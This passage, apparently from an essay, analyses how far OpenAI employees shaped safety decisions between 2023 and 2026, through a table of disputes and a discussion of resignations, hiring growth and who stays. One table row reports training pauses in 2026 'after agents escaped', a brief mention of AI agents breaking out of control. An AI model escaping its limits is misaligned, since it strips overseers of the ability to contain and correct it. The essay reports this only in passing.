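| Computing power for safety, 2024 | The team's leaders and others resigned | A safety committee, but not the computers |
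| Exit agreements, 2024 | Kokotajlo refused to sign | OpenAI dropped them |
| Nonprofit control, 2025 | Former staff appealed to the attorneys general | The nonprofit kept control |
| The super PAC, 2026 | Staff protested and funded a rival | Brockman stopped giving |
| Training pauses, 2026 | Senior staff supported the ability to slow down | Two pauses, after agents escaped |
| Dismissals, 2026 | The three published a letter | METR stayed, with limited access |
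| Resignations, 2026 | Coxon and Robinson left | No decision clearly linked to them |

Staff were most successful when people who didn't share their beliefs wanted the same thing. Nearly everyone had a reason to save OpenAI in 2023 and to protect vested shares in 2024. In 2025 the former employees could appeal to two attorneys general. Brockman's donation is the main exception, since employees seem to have opposed it largely because of their views on regulation, and OpenAI lost nothing by giving way.

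Resigning was a poor way to win expensive concessions from a company, which can usually manage without one person. A threat to resign can be more powerful because the company can still avoid the loss by giving way, but safety researchers mostly announced their departures after deciding to go. The 2023 threat also had unusual backing from Microsoft, which was offering jobs and could supply the computers. Nobody was offering such terms to a group that wanted to build AI more slowly.

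Public disputes may understate the influence of staff beliefs, though. When a researcher persuades a manager to run another test, it usually doesn't lead to a resignation or a news story. People inside OpenAI presumably argued for the pauses of 2026 and had no need to publish a letter once they had won. But the public record contains no case in which staff beliefs alone made a lab give up a large amount of money, time or computing power.

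### Who stays behind

Departures could make the next dispute harder for safety-minded employees to win. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees care enough about safety to object to a reckless decision. If half of those 30 leave, 15 of the remaining 85 would object, or about 18%. If the company then hires 15 replacements, of whom one in ten would object, the share falls to about 16.5%. The people who leave are probably also the ones most willing to risk their jobs.

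Growth has changed the makeup of OpenAI's staff more than departures have. The company had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 8,000 in October 2026. Even if nobody had left, the people who went through the board crisis would now make up less than a tenth of the staff. The roughly 14 safety researchers who left, by Kokotajlo's count, are few next to more than 7,000 new employees, although many of those who left had rare skills and knew what OpenAI had promised.

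Not everyone who leaves does so over the mission. Mira Murati and two senior research leaders announced their departures on the same day in September 2024, and Altman called the changes amicable and uncoordinated, according to Fortune (2024). Murati may have had private objections, but her resignation can't be counted as a protest without evidence of them.

People who stay don't necessarily care less. Friends of Kokotajlo kept working on AGI safety at OpenAI, some on similar projects in other teams. Two years after that exodus, employees were still protesting Brockman's donations and spending their own money to oppose them. Whether people leave may depend less on how much they care than on whether they think they can still do good inside.

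That judgement is hard to make fairly from inside a lab. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority and incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view at an AI company, so it isn't surprising when staff conclude that their own company should win the race. An employee with valuable shares and interesting work has a strong reason to believe that staying helps. Each time someone who disagrees leaves, fewer colleagues remain to argue the other side.
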